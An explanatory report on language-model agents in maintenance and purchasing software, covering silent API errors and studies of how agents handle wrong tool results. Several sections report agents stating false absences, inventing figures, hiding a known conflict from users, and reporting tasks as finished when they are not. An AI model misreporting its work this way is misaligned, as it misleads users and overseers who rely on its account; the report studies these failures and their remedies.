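# Risks of language models that run maintenance and supply-chain software for users who cannot check the results

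## What happens when a language model runs maintenance and supply-chain software for a user?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, code or commands in reply to a request. Companies that sell maintenance and supply-chain software now connect language models to their products, so that a planner or a technician can type a request in ordinary words and have the software look up records, fill in forms and place orders. The user usually gets back a few lines of text. To check them, the user often has to open the same screens that the language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

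### What the records are for

A maintenance system is software that tracks equipment, inspections and repairs. Vendors sell it as CMMS (computerized maintenance management system) or EAM (enterprise asset management). The version from SAP, the German business-software company, holds a master record for each piece of equipment, plans for future maintenance, notifications of damage, and work orders. A work order authorises one maintenance job and specifies the equipment, the work, the deadline and the parts. An ERP (enterprise resource planning) system covers the rest of the business, including purchasing, stock, production, sales and accounts, and links these functions together. Data can pass between the two kinds of system. For example, Oracle, SAP's American rival, connects its maintenance product to its supply-chain and finance applications, so that the labour and materials on a work order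 are recorded in the cost accounts.

Companies treat these databases as systems of record, meaning the authoritative account of their assets, stock, orders and money. People act on the records without checking them against the shelf or the machine, so a single wrong entry can lead directly to a wrong action. If a work order has the wrong pump number, the technician strips down a healthy pump while the leaking one keeps running. A buyer who finds zero bearings in the stock record buys more, even if forty are in the storeroom, and a wrong delivery address sends a lorry to the wrong depot. Missing records also do harm. Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to its Postmaintenance Work Recorder lists the gaps that unrecorded repairs leave in asset history, inventory usage, labour tracking and cost accounting.

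Oracle's sales material distinguishes this older software from what the company now sells on top of it. In *Introducing Fusion Agentic Applications*, Voisin (2026) describes systems of record as software that follows fixed rules and records what happens, and the new layer as agents that "continuously analyze, decide, and execute work".

### One request from start to finish

An agent is a language model set up to act in steps, calling other software and reading the results. The invented example below shows these steps.

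A maintenance planner looks after a plant with 400 open pump work orders, of which 60 are overdue. Each job needs one new seal, the part that stops fluid leaking out around the pump's shaft. The planner types a request to order one seal for every overdue pump work order, so the correct order is 60 seals.

The model receives that sentence together with a list of tools, which are other programs it may call, and a short English description of each. Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to the Maintenance Work Order Builder lists four tools. One finds, creates and updates work orders, one retrieves an asset's details from its number, one looks up the standard operations and materials for a type of job, and one produces a link to the screen where a person can edit the work order. The model picks a tool by matching the request to the descriptions. The same tool is used to look up a work order and to close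 one, so the choice of tool alone does not show whether the agent is about to read a record or change it.

Next the model writes a tool call, a single request to another program. The request goes through that program's API, the interface it provides for other programs, and has to fit the schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values that the API accepts. The planner's sentence becomes something like "find work orders where the asset is a pump, the status is open and the due date has passed." The model only writes this request. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, sends it and can check or block it first. Maximo, IBM's maintenance system, has a feature that translates sentences into queries, which IBM (2026) extended in April to job plans, preventive maintenance and many inventory records.

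In the example, the maintenance system then ignores the "overdue" filter and returns all 400 open pump work orders. Some APIs skip a filter they do not recognise instead of rejecting the request. The response contains no error message, and every row is a genuine pump work order.

The agent adds the result to what it already has and chooses the next step, repeating this until the model replies instead of making another call. Here the agent counts the rows, looks up the seal's part number, and calls the purchasing system with a quantity of 400. That call creates a purchase order for 340 more seals than the plant needs, and a supplier will act on it. The planner receives only the reply "I have ordered the seals needed."

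A silent error is a wrong result that looks like a success. This one is awkward because every step after the search was a reasonable response to the step before it, and 400 seals is the right number for 400 work orders.

An agent may get very little information back from a real system. In an IBM tutorial for building a Maximo agent, the sample tool sends a request to create a service request (a report that something needs attention), checks for status code 201, the web's standard code for "created", and returns only the sentence "Service request created successfully" to the model. The model never receives the new record's number or the values that Maximo stored, so it can tell the user what it asked for but can't compare that with what was saved. Tutorials simplify, and a company building a tool for daily use could return the whole record, but it would have to think of doing so.

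### What is on sale

Products differ in what they let the model do. Some only answer questions, some prepare a change for a person to make, and some make the change themselves. Makers use the words "assistant" and "agent" for all of these, so the label is a poor guide to what a product does.

Maximo's assistant went from answering questions to carrying out tasks in about a year. IBM introduced Maximo Assistant in June 2025 to answer questions about asset data, such as which work orders lack job plans. According to the manual for that generation, IBM's *Using the AI assistant*, it can find and retrieve data but cannot automate tasks or create or edit anything. Support for agents arrived with a release that IBM (2026) dated 25 June. In version 9.2, according to IBM's *Working smarter with agentic workflows in Maximo Assistant*, a supervisor agent breaks a request into steps and carries them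 out with the tools it has. Through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting language models to other software), users can change the status of a work order and create follow-up work orders and service requests by asking. A company can also turn its existing automation scripts into tools. Reliabilityweb's *Introducing Maximo Application Suite 9.2* adds that customers can connect their own agents to Maximo's APIs, with work moving across EAM, ERP and other platforms.

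The underlying model doesn't have to be specialized for equipment such as pumps. In July IBM (2026) added support for gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that anyone can download. IBM has also announced that the AI features behind its asset-condition summaries will "soon" create or update work orders with minimal user intervention.

*How to Interact with Joule*, a training lesson on SAP's assistant, sorts requests into informational, navigational, transactional, analytical and creative ones, and notes that a single conversation can run from a question through to an action. SAP's *Detailing Business AI in Sourcing and Procurement* describes transactional requests with serious consequences. A purchaser can have Joule change the delivery dates on purchase orders or record supplier confirmations for up to ten orders at a time, and an accountant can have it cancel a supplier's invoice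 or lift the block on paying one. SAP has since built a wider workspace, Joule Work, across its whole product range. Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, reported in October that it was generally available, and quoted SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, describing it as "where you put your intent and get work done". Customers may not yet use it widely, though. When SAP (2026) presented its customers that same month, the head of procurement at Novartis described a recently launched pilot.

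Other SAP products only offer advice or a draft. One feature searches the maintenance history for orders that solved similar incidents, and the user selects one to copy. The *Maintenance Planner Agent* suggests changes to the maintenance schedule and reprioritises the backlog. On the product page, SAP advertises a 40% rise in planner productivity and a 1% cut in unplanned downtime but doesn't explain how it arrived at either figure.

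Oracle has the longest catalogue and counts more than 100 agents in its supply-chain suite alone. The agents on a list it published in February (Oracle, 2026) vary in how much they do. One only estimates what a work order will cost, while another works out which spare part will fix a customer's problem and orders it automatically. The Work Order Builder also takes action, creating and updating work orders from a chat, although it cannot handle material transactions. Voisin puts the number of customers "live or deploying" agents at 7,000, but this figure includes customers who are still getting ready and covers human resources and finance as well as supply chains.

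Oracle's purchasing agent is the best documented case of drafting. In the example in Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to creating purchase requisitions (internal requests to buy something), an employee wants two widescreen monitors. The agent shows the top three matches from the catalogue and marks one as the best. The employee clicks either Approve or Request Change. A cart then shows the items, delivery address and total, and the employee can still change a quantity or remove a line before submitting. Each of these pauses is an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to accept or reject an action. A later version, described in Oracle's *AI Agent* update, also checks the company's purchasing rules before it searches the catalogue.

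Even here, the employee approves some choices that the software made. The quantity defaults to one for an item outside the catalogue. If the employee types a purchasing category that has no exact match, the agent fills in the best match it can find.

Approval steps may also be temporary. Ultimo, a maintenance-software company owned by the vendor IFS, has an agent that scans incoming work requests for signs of a safety incident, such as a request to repair a machine that doesn't mention a forklift accident as a safety problem. The agent files an incident report, which goes into the same list as reports from staff for a safety manager to handle. In Plant Services' *Why agentic AI is revolutionizing enterprise asset management*, Ultimo's head of product management, Chris van den Belt, said that early customers had found real incidents this way, and some false positives. He also asked listeners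 to imagine an agent that removes ineffective inspections. A person would handle its suggestions at first, but over time the system could process them automatically, and the user would step in afterwards if a decision had been wrong.

### What the user can know afterwards

Users can step in afterwards only if they know that something happened. This report calls the minimum they need to know "user-level understanding". A user has it when they know, for a finished request, what the agent asked of each system, which data the answer rests on, and what the agent changed. They don't need to know how a language model works inside. This is roughly what a planner would expect to hear from a colleague who had done the same job.

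Current products are best at reporting the changes they make. After creating a supplier confirmation, Joule shows a success message and a button that opens the new record. Oracle's purchasing agent ends by giving a requisition number that links to the details. In both cases, the user learns that the change went through but has to click to see what it contains.

The user usually can't see the request that the model sends to the software. SAP's lesson on Joule describes the steps as executed "behind the scenes" and presents this as a convenience. There is a partial exception when Joule updates delivery dates on many purchase orders at once. It schedules background jobs, each with a button that opens a monitoring screen with the parameters already filled in, so a purchaser can see which orders the job was meant to cover. The lesson names four parameters for choosing orders: company code, supplier,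 purchasing group and purchasing organization. None of these selects orders by lateness, so a purchaser who wants new dates only for one supplier's late orders has good reason to open the monitoring screen.

For the planner with the pumps, the error was visible only in the data that came back. The agent did request overdue work orders, so a display of its query would have shown the "overdue" filter in place and wrongly reassured the planner.

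Oracle's workspace for maintenance supervisors lists overdue work orders and parts shortages, and can suggest a requisition for a missing part. Oracle's *AI Agentic App* guide describes it as an early release that is off by default. When a supervisor asks which work orders are at risk this week, the software sends the question to one or more agents and merges their output into "a single, unified answer". Oracle tells supervisors to review recommended actions for accuracy, and to confirm that certain scheduled processes have finished if data seems to be missing. Both instructions are sensible, but the second helps only a supervisor who notices that data is missing. The display of overdue work is labelled "Last 30 Days", so it would seem to leave out a job that fell due six weeks ago, and the merged answer may not mention that limit.

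IBM similarly cautions in its manual for the 9.1 assistant that the assistant might not find work orders with missing or incomplete descriptions, or might misrepresent them. A user who gets a list of twelve work orders can't tell from the list if a thirteenth was left out.

Joule's answers to informational questions often include links to their sources, which is helpful. But it is not always clear what type of answer Joule has given. SAP's support note *Joule configuration checking when it cannot return the response* covers cases where a user asks for an action and gets text from the help documentation instead. The note refers readers to a second support article, on recognising response types, to find out whether Joule selected the action at all.

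The missing information exists. An add-on agent for Maximo that IBM Community (2026) featured in January offers a full trace of the messages between the agent and Maximo. A trace like that would include the planner's query, the 400 rows and the order for 400 seals, but in the format that programs exchange, full of field names and codes. IBM sells the newer Maximo Assistant partly on the promise that users no longer need to understand schemas or build queries, so users who rely on it for that reason are badly placed to audit such a trace.

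The one-line reply to the planner omits the query and the data, and the only detail it gives about the change is that an order exists. A slightly longer reply, such as "I have ordered 400 seals for 400 overdue work orders", would contain the same error, but a planner with even a rough idea of the backlog would question the number.

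## How can a software call succeed and still give a wrong answer?

When a program answers a request over the web, it attaches a status code. Codes in the 400s and 500s mean the request failed, and an agent that receives one can try something else. Code 200, "OK", only confirms that the server processed the request and replied. The reply may answer a different question from the one the agent asked, as happened when the maintenance system ignored the planner's "overdue" filter.

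### Six kinds of silent error

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four almost identical requests to a commercial service that searches for people by seniority and employer size. The service writes the range from 51 to 200 employees with a comma, as "51,200".

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
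| vp | (left out) | 160,884 |

All four replies had code 200 and no error message. The request for "51-200" used a hyphen where the service expects a comma, so the service dropped the range and found exactly as many people as it did with no range. The pump example had the same fault, an ignored filter.

The service lists vice presidents only as "vp", so when it received the request for "vice_president", it searched for that unknown term and found nobody. An agent could easily report that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

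Li and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous than an empty result, which at least looks suspicious. In maintenance, though, an empty result may not look suspicious, because it is often good news. A supervisor who asks for overdue safety inspections and gets none back has little reason to look further.

A server can also reinterpret a value. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) found that the search in ChIP-Atlas, a biology database, returns similar matches instead of exact ones, so it can't distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form. A parts catalogue with this kind of search would mix up seals whose names differ by one character.

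Models can also replace the value a user asked for with a different one. A car-sales service in the SilentProbe tests accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars, but its description of the condition field lists only "used or new". When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got back a plausible list of the wrong cars.

Another common fault is treating part of a list as the whole. Many APIs return long lists one page at a time or cap the number of rows, and an agent may read only the first page. Singh and colleagues saw an agent present results from an electron microscopy database as complete when the API had capped them.

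Singh and colleagues audited 15 scientific tools that agents can use through a platform called ToolUniverse and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. The APIs caused 52 of these, and wrappers, the code that connects an API to an agent, caused another 25. The tool in IBM's tutorial, which passes the model one sentence instead of the new record, is such a wrapper. The tests targeted faults the researchers already suspected, so 91 in 198 is not an estimate of how often such tools fail. But a better language model would not have removed most of these faults, because the information was lost before it reached the model.

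A software call can succeed and return a value that was correct when it was recorded but is now out of date. Suppose a system copies the stock count at six in the morning, when the storeroom holds forty bearings, and an agent reads the copy at noon, when two are left. If the reply carries no date, no model can tell from the reply alone that the count is old. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) simulated internal company systems for orders, inventory, staff records and other data, and made them return results that could not answer the question. When the result was out of date, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a misleading answer in 18.6% of cases.

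Finally, a model searching a database needs the right table names, column names and values, and it may guess them. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined 900 records of agents doing simulated office tasks, some of which were questions about a database of customers and orders. The models were IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1.

Granite typically began by querying a table called "orders", but the table's real name was "enterprise_orders". The database returned an error, and in many runs Granite then looked up the correct name. A wrong filter value causes no such error. When Granite guessed "SW" as the code for a region, the database correctly found no matching rows, and Granite reported zero without checking.

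An error is even harder to spot when the model uses the wrong column but that column exists. When a question asked for orders above 24,734, Granite and Llama sometimes compared that figure with the order ID numbers instead of the order amounts. Both columns hold numbers, so the query ran and returned a believable count. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes couldn't find the company named in a question and answered about one with a similar name. An agent that did this in a purchasing system could place an order with the wrong supplier.

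Much of this was easy to prevent. On the simplest database tasks, Granite solved 13 of 30 unaided and all 30 when instructed to look up the table and column names first. A similar instruction, with an added rule for missing companies, raised DeepSeek's score on a harder set from 53% to 88%. Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company behind the benchmark, but others could repeat these simple before-and-after counts.

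### When software can catch the mistake

The main result of SilentProbe is that an API's response to a mistake depends on where its publisher wrote the rules. The publisher can list a field's permitted values in a schema, in a form that a program can check, or explain them in an English sentence, which only the caller can act on.

Li and colleagues first examined 721,320 parameters, the fields that a caller can fill in, from 2,501 publicly available API descriptions. Only 7.5% of the parameters have a list of permitted values, and only 15.2% have any rule that a program can check, such as a number range or a date format. Many of the others need no rule, because a free-text comment, for example, can contain anything. But 40.1% of the API descriptions state at least one rule in English that the schema leaves out.

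The researchers then deliberately sent wrong values to live services from 27 vendors, using values that a language model might plausibly produce, such as "c-level" for "c_suite". For each wrong value, they compared three requests: one without the field, one with a correct value and one with the wrong value. If the wrong value gives the same result as leaving the field out, the service has ignored the value. If the correct value finds records and the wrong one finds none, the service has treated an unknown term as a search without matches.

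In some of the 219 scored tests, the service interpreted the input as intended, which counts as correct behaviour. In the rest, all 111 mistakes in fields with a checkable rule produced an explicit error. Where the rule existed only in English, 44 of 61 mistakes failed silently.

Nearly all of the honest errors (110 of 111) came from Monid, the intermediary that the researchers used to reach the vendors. Monid checks each request against the schema before passing it on, so most of the faulty requests never reached a vendor. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about whether vendors with tidy schemas write more careful software. A checkable rule makes it possible to stop a bad request, but only if the vendor or an intermediary runs the check.

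Even Monid's checks had gaps. The researchers sent five services a parameter that was not in the schema. One returned an error, but the other four ignored the parameter and returned normal results. A misnamed "overdue" filter would be ignored in the same way.

Monid's errors named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, which is the information an agent needs to correct the request. But when a vendor rejected a request, the message was only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

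All the SilentProbe authors disclose that they work for Monid, which sells the kind of strict request checker they recommend, so their conclusion favours their employer. They have released the data with an identifier for every call, so outsiders can check individual results. Their tests covered only cheap, read-only commercial data services, such as people search and car listings, and no ERP or maintenance systems. The basic problem also occurs elsewhere, however. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

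### What agents do with a wrong result

Li and colleagues also gave tasks in everyday English to twelve models from eight model families. One field was a person's department, which the service describes only with an example ("e.g. 'executive'"). The service accepts "hr" and "it" but returns zero people for "human_resources", "engineering" and "security". The models had no way to guess the accepted terms and failed in all 88 attempts. In two other fields, where the description listed all the permitted terms, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

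The researchers then let the agents continue until they had an answer for the user. In 94 runs, the agent's last query returned zero rows. The results were:

- In 12% of these runs the agent detected the problem, which here means that it tried another term before answering.
- None of the agents that tried again found the right term.
- In 41% the agent told the user that something was absent when it was not, for example that nobody works in engineering at US companies.
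- In 12% the agent invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers.

The 12% detection figure probably understates detection slightly, because an agent that suspected the filter and told the user, but did not try again, was counted as having missed the problem. Most answers contained some caveat, while 28% stated a false absence with none. Even a caveat leaves the user to find the fault with less information than the agent had.

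One agent made things worse by trying to recover. Two searches for engineers had wrongly returned nothing, so it removed the department filter. The next search returned 42,619,384 rows because the software ignored another filter.

The remedy was to add the permitted terms to the schema as a checkable list. Failures on the department field fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89, and the same change fixed the search for certified pre-owned cars. However, this remedy requires knowing the terms, which the researchers had to find by trial and error because the vendor had not published them.

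Zero is an odd enough answer to prompt some caution, but a plausible wrong number is harder to notice. Kraishan (2026) found this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which ran 1,920 trials with simulated file systems, share trading, travel bookings and support tickets. In most trials, Kraishan made one tool call go wrong. Some agents received an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that a tool was unavailable. Others received a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. A separate model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

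Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion that happened to be right.

The wrong values did little damage to the simulated systems, which agents left in the expected final state about as often as when nothing had gone wrong. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value an agent only reads changes what the agent reports but not what it does. This is less reassuring for a purchasing agent, which may read a count from one system and enter it into another as an order quantity.

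Kraishan used an ordinary version and a reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek (the separate models V3 and R1) and Qwen3. A reasoning version works through a problem at length before it replies. None of the six was among the strongest models of the time. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones. They changed their next step more often but did not recover from faults more often.

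Kraishan also told the two Claude versions to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported a similar gap between obvious and hidden faults. Recovery rates fell by 37.15% when a tool failed without an explicit error.

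Incomplete data may be the hardest case. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents multi-step tasks with real files and databases and introduced faults into 2,100 runs. The agents used DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Depending on the model, they reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently gave a wrong one in 6% to 26%. When a tool reported success but returned partial or otherwise degraded data, the share of confident wrong answers rose to 38.3%.

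In one of these runs, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. The agent added correctly and invented nothing, although Kaynar and colleagues class this as fabrication.

Agents behaved much better when a tool plainly refused. When the operating system denied access to a file, they admitted failure in 78.1% of runs. The researchers tested whether the reply caused this difference by making the same call fail at the same point and changing only the reply. Partial data led to confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a message that the data was unavailable.

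In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, monitored each run and sent corrections when it detected a problem. Ordinary code then checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in the tool results, or recalculated totals from the rows. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

For partial data the improvement was much smaller, from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started supervising only after an error appeared, and incomplete data usually produces no error. The final check didn't help much either, because it compared the answer with the rows the agent had received, and the $32,000 figure would match those rows.

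When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's results, but Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary ones that could still comment on each result, whereas Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning altogether. Together, the results suggest that some written thinking helps, but that more of it does not reliably help further.

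The evidence on instructions is also mixed. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, telling agents never to invent a value reduced confident wrong answers, but not when the data was partial. A different instruction worked much better in the study by Sethi and colleagues. In their simulated company systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but returned nothing usable, misleading answers reached 45.3% for the worst type of fault, in which the word "REDACTED" replaced the value. The researchers then required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before every answer, and misleading answers across all types of fault fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

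The difference probably arises because a model could see the faults in Sethi and colleagues' study if it looked for them. Their cut-off responses ended before the requested value and misled the model in only 3.5% of cases, even without the new instruction. A list of 400 genuine work orders has no such gap, and a model can't tell by reading it carefully that 340 of them don't belong.

### Company systems and newer models

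None of these experiments used a real ERP or maintenance system, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results there.

Models are likely to do worse with local codes. One service in the SilentProbe tests gave no permitted values for its language field, yet every model correctly wrote "en" for English, because that code is an international standard. No such standard covers one factory's use of "B7" for its pump hall. The way companies build tools for agents may add to the problem. Li and colleagues found that permitted values were listed only in English sentences for 2.4% of the parameters on Monid and 0.3% of those in the public collection. They suspect that people write descriptions for agents by hand, whereas many public schemas are generated from program code that already contains the list. A company that turns its own scripts into tools for Maximo would probably write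 the descriptions by hand too.

The researchers had to guess a vendor's vocabulary, but a company can fix its own schemas by copying in the status codes, locations and suppliers already in its database. This works well for a dozen status codes, but for fifty thousand part numbers the agent would need a separate tool to look up the right one. A wrong number that belongs to another real part would still pass the check.

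Newer models still have this problem, judging by *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted believable wrong answers in web search results, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated them in 49% to 59% of cases. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, the models switched to the wrong answer at least a third of the time. A model that reads a stock record has even less protection, because it has no earlier knowledge of how many bearings are on the shelf to compare with the record.

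The researchers' main experiment tested 14 models, including gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model that IBM added to Maximo in July. That model repeated 77.2% of the believable wrong search results. It also accepted 58.0% of the calculations that the researchers altered by up to a factor of two, although it could do 89.3% of the same calculations correctly on its own.

Models sometimes detect a conflict without reporting it. In 173 runs, a reasoning version of Qwen3 relayed a wrong calculation to the user. Its reasoning contained the correct value in 111 of those runs, but it warned the user in only 12.

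Some models resist wrong results better than others. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted only 8.3% of the altered calculations, compared with 41.1% of the believable wrong search results. A model can redo a sum itself, but it has to request more data to check a stock count or a list of work orders. The test closest to the pump example is a counting task by Dip and colleagues, in which an API ignored or misapplied part of the request. Three GPT-5.6 models gave the wrong count in 70.2% of those runs.

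## How do models fail at maintenance work?

Most of the experiments described so far used tidy data, and the failures began when software returned the wrong part of it. Maintenance records are seldom tidy. Technicians often fill in a work order after the job, in a few words of their own, and an agent may have to rely on that description years later.

### What the records look like

*Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes the records of 32 sites with tens of thousands of machines. The work orders are free text, often incomplete and full of jargon. Failure codes, the short labels for what went wrong, are inconsistent or missing. Systems use different identifiers, timestamps don't line up, and units vary. Sensors add thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

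When maintenance records lack failure codes, an agent has to read the technicians' notes to count failures. Suppose one technician writes "seal gone", another "pump weeping again" and another "leak at shaft". An agent that searches for "seal failure" finds none of these jobs.

In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) worked with work orders that had no codes. The orders were for chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning. The researchers used a language model to draft codes from ISO 14224, an international standard for equipment records in the oil and gas industry, and ended up with 137. Software then matched the old work orders to the codes, so any later figure for how often a part fails depends on how accurate that matching was.

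Names and gaps in the data also cause trouble. In the data behind *AssetOpsBench*, a test of maintenance agents described below, the sensor for what an operator calls "energy consumption" is named "power input". "Tonnage" is the rate at which a chiller removes heat, not its weight. Most gaps in the sensor readings occur because a machine was switched off, not because a sensor broke, so an agent that fills them in erases evidence that the machine was off.

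### Can agents repair the records?

A company might ask an agent to clean messy records first. Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, tested six models on this task, using invented vehicle repair logs with the types of error found in a real log from a Colombian industrial group. For each record, the agent could check the list of vehicles, the catalogue of repairs and the daily odometer readings. It then had to accept the record, reject it or correct one field.

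The table shows how often two of the models chose the right action.

| What was wrong with the record | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Vehicle does not belong to the fleet | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Entry only tests the computer system | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Empty field | 99.3% | 100% |
| Typo or invalid term | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| Device name or other identifier in place of the number plate | 9.3% | 27.7% |
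| Wrong end date | 0% | 0% |

A wrong end date is harder to spot than an empty field or a typo because it looks like any other date. If a van is logged as being in the workshop on a day when its odometer shows 200 kilometres of driving, the agent can find the conflict only by looking up the odometer readings. None of the six models corrected any of the wrong end dates, although all of them had access to the readings.

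The researchers deliberately gave the agents no examples of errors. Telling the agents to compare dates with odometer readings might well help, as a similar instruction did in Roig's database tests.

The test logs contained six faulty records for every sound one. Mistakes on sound records matter more in a log where most records are sound. At the rate in the table, gpt-oss-120b would mishandle about 270 of every 10,000 sound records.

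### The main test of maintenance agents

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of how models do maintenance work. The team, mostly from IBM, spent 18 months with reliability engineers, whose job is to keep equipment from failing, and wrote 141 scenarios about four chillers and two air handling units. The agents could use 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years.

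Four specialist agents share the work. One fetches sensor data, one matches types of failure to the sensors that can detect them, one makes forecasts and one analyses work orders. A single specialist is enough for 99 of the scenarios, and 42 need several.

Each scenario includes an expert's description of a correct response. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compares the agent's steps and answer with that description and judges whether the agent completed the task, used the right data and reached the expected result. The researchers checked its judgments against those of four experts on 40 tasks. On task completion, agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves room for error. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own work, which is not ideal, though it did not score highest.

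GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the scenarios when a supervisor agent called one specialist at a time and read the result before deciding what to do next. When the supervisor had to set the whole plan before starting, GPT-4.1's score fell to 38%, and the best score by any model was 46%. A supervisor following a fixed plan can't adjust to an unexpected result halfway through.

GPT-4.1 used the right data in 77% of scenarios, so in at least 12% it had the right data and still failed.

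The smaller models did much worse on work orders than on sensor readings. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B answered 15 of 20 questions about sensor data and 19 of 23 about forecasting, but only 2 of 36 about work orders. Llama 3.3 70B answered 12 about sensor data, 20 about forecasting and 7 about work orders. Some plants keep their data on site, so they need models small enough to run there. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), which tests agents on equipment-health data, classes leading models such as GPT-6 Astra as too large for a plant's own hardware.

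Patel and colleagues found that in roughly 10% of the runs they analysed, an agent should have asked for clarification and didn't. When they let specialist agents question the supervisor at any point, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, or about ten more scenarios. The supervisor was another agent, not a person, and had presumably left out details it already had when it passed on the task.

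### When no forecast is possible

In Scenario 507, the agent must predict the energy consumption of Chiller 9 for the week of 27 April 2020. It has to work out that it needs the "power input" sensor, then fetch and examine the recent readings. Every reading from 20 to 25 April is 0.0 because the chiller was off. The correct response is to explain this and say that there is not enough data for a forecast. Researchers call it abstention when a model answers that something cannot be determined instead of giving a value.

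An agent can fail this scenario without getting an error message. Six days of zeros form a valid table, and a forecasting program that receives them would most likely predict zero kilowatt-hours, which looks like an answer.

It would probably be wrong. Scenario 511 is a request to forecast the same chiller's energy use from data for the week of 27 April itself. The engineers expect the agent to produce a forecast, which suggests that the chiller was running again by then.

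The two questions are worded almost identically, so an agent that always forecasts fails question 507, and one that always declines fails question 511. To pass both, an agent has to check the readings and correctly interpret what a run of zeros means for a chiller. A planner would want to be told that the chiller had been idle, whether or not the agent produced a forecast.

### Claiming to have finished

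Overstated completion is a silent error in which an agent reports a task as done although it isn't.

Patel and colleagues used an automated procedure to look for failures in 881 runs. For each run, it could record up to two types of failure that were missing from an existing list. It labelled 122 cases as overstated completion, which the paper reports as 23.8%.

The 23.8% is most likely a share of 513 newly labelled failures rather than of all 881 runs. The paper doesn't state the base, but 513 is the only whole number that fits both this percentage, for 122 cases, and the 21.4% it gives for 110 cases of confusing output. If so, the procedure found overstated completion in at most 13.8% of runs (122 of 881), which is still a lot for an error that the user can't see.

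Many failures are easier to notice. A user who gets no answer, for example, at least knows to look elsewhere. IBM later ran a public competition on the same benchmark. Of 36,884 failure labels in the competition runs, the most common was the lack of a final answer (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*).

### Work orders in the competition

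The competition is more recent than the original test but gives little evidence about newer models, because all the teams had to use Llama 3 70B. They could change only the planning instructions or the code that carried out the plan. The best public planning score was 72.73%, or 8 of 11 questions. One entry reached that score with only cosmetic changes to the starter code.

The results for individual questions are more revealing. Each row below covers more than 240 runs, again with a language model as judge.

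| Request | Completed | Invented content | Clear and justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the basic details of one chiller | 81.1% | 14.3% | 84.8% |
| Fetch one machine's work orders for 2017 | 0.8% | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Summarise one machine's events for June 2020 | 0% | 73.1% | 37.6% |
| Group three years of repairs that could share a stoppage | 0% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

Almost every run failed on the request for the 2017 work orders, even though it is a simple lookup. More than half of the runs gave an answer that the judge found clear and well justified but that did not complete the task. The final round included three hidden questions about work orders. On each, none of the 35 runs succeeded, and at least 80% contained invented content.

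The competition's organisers conclude that models are weak at reasoning over long maintenance histories. They may be right, but when so many differently built agents score almost zero on a lookup, the work-order tool or the expected answer could also be at fault. Either way, agents that couldn't retrieve the work orders should have reported that, but most of them made something up.

Some teams' code may have encouraged this. The most common design among the 121 programs for carrying out the plan, used in 28.9% of them, caught an error and continued with partial results. This keeps an agent from crashing, but it replaces an explicit error with incomplete data. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, incomplete data led to confident wrong answers more often than a plain refusal did.

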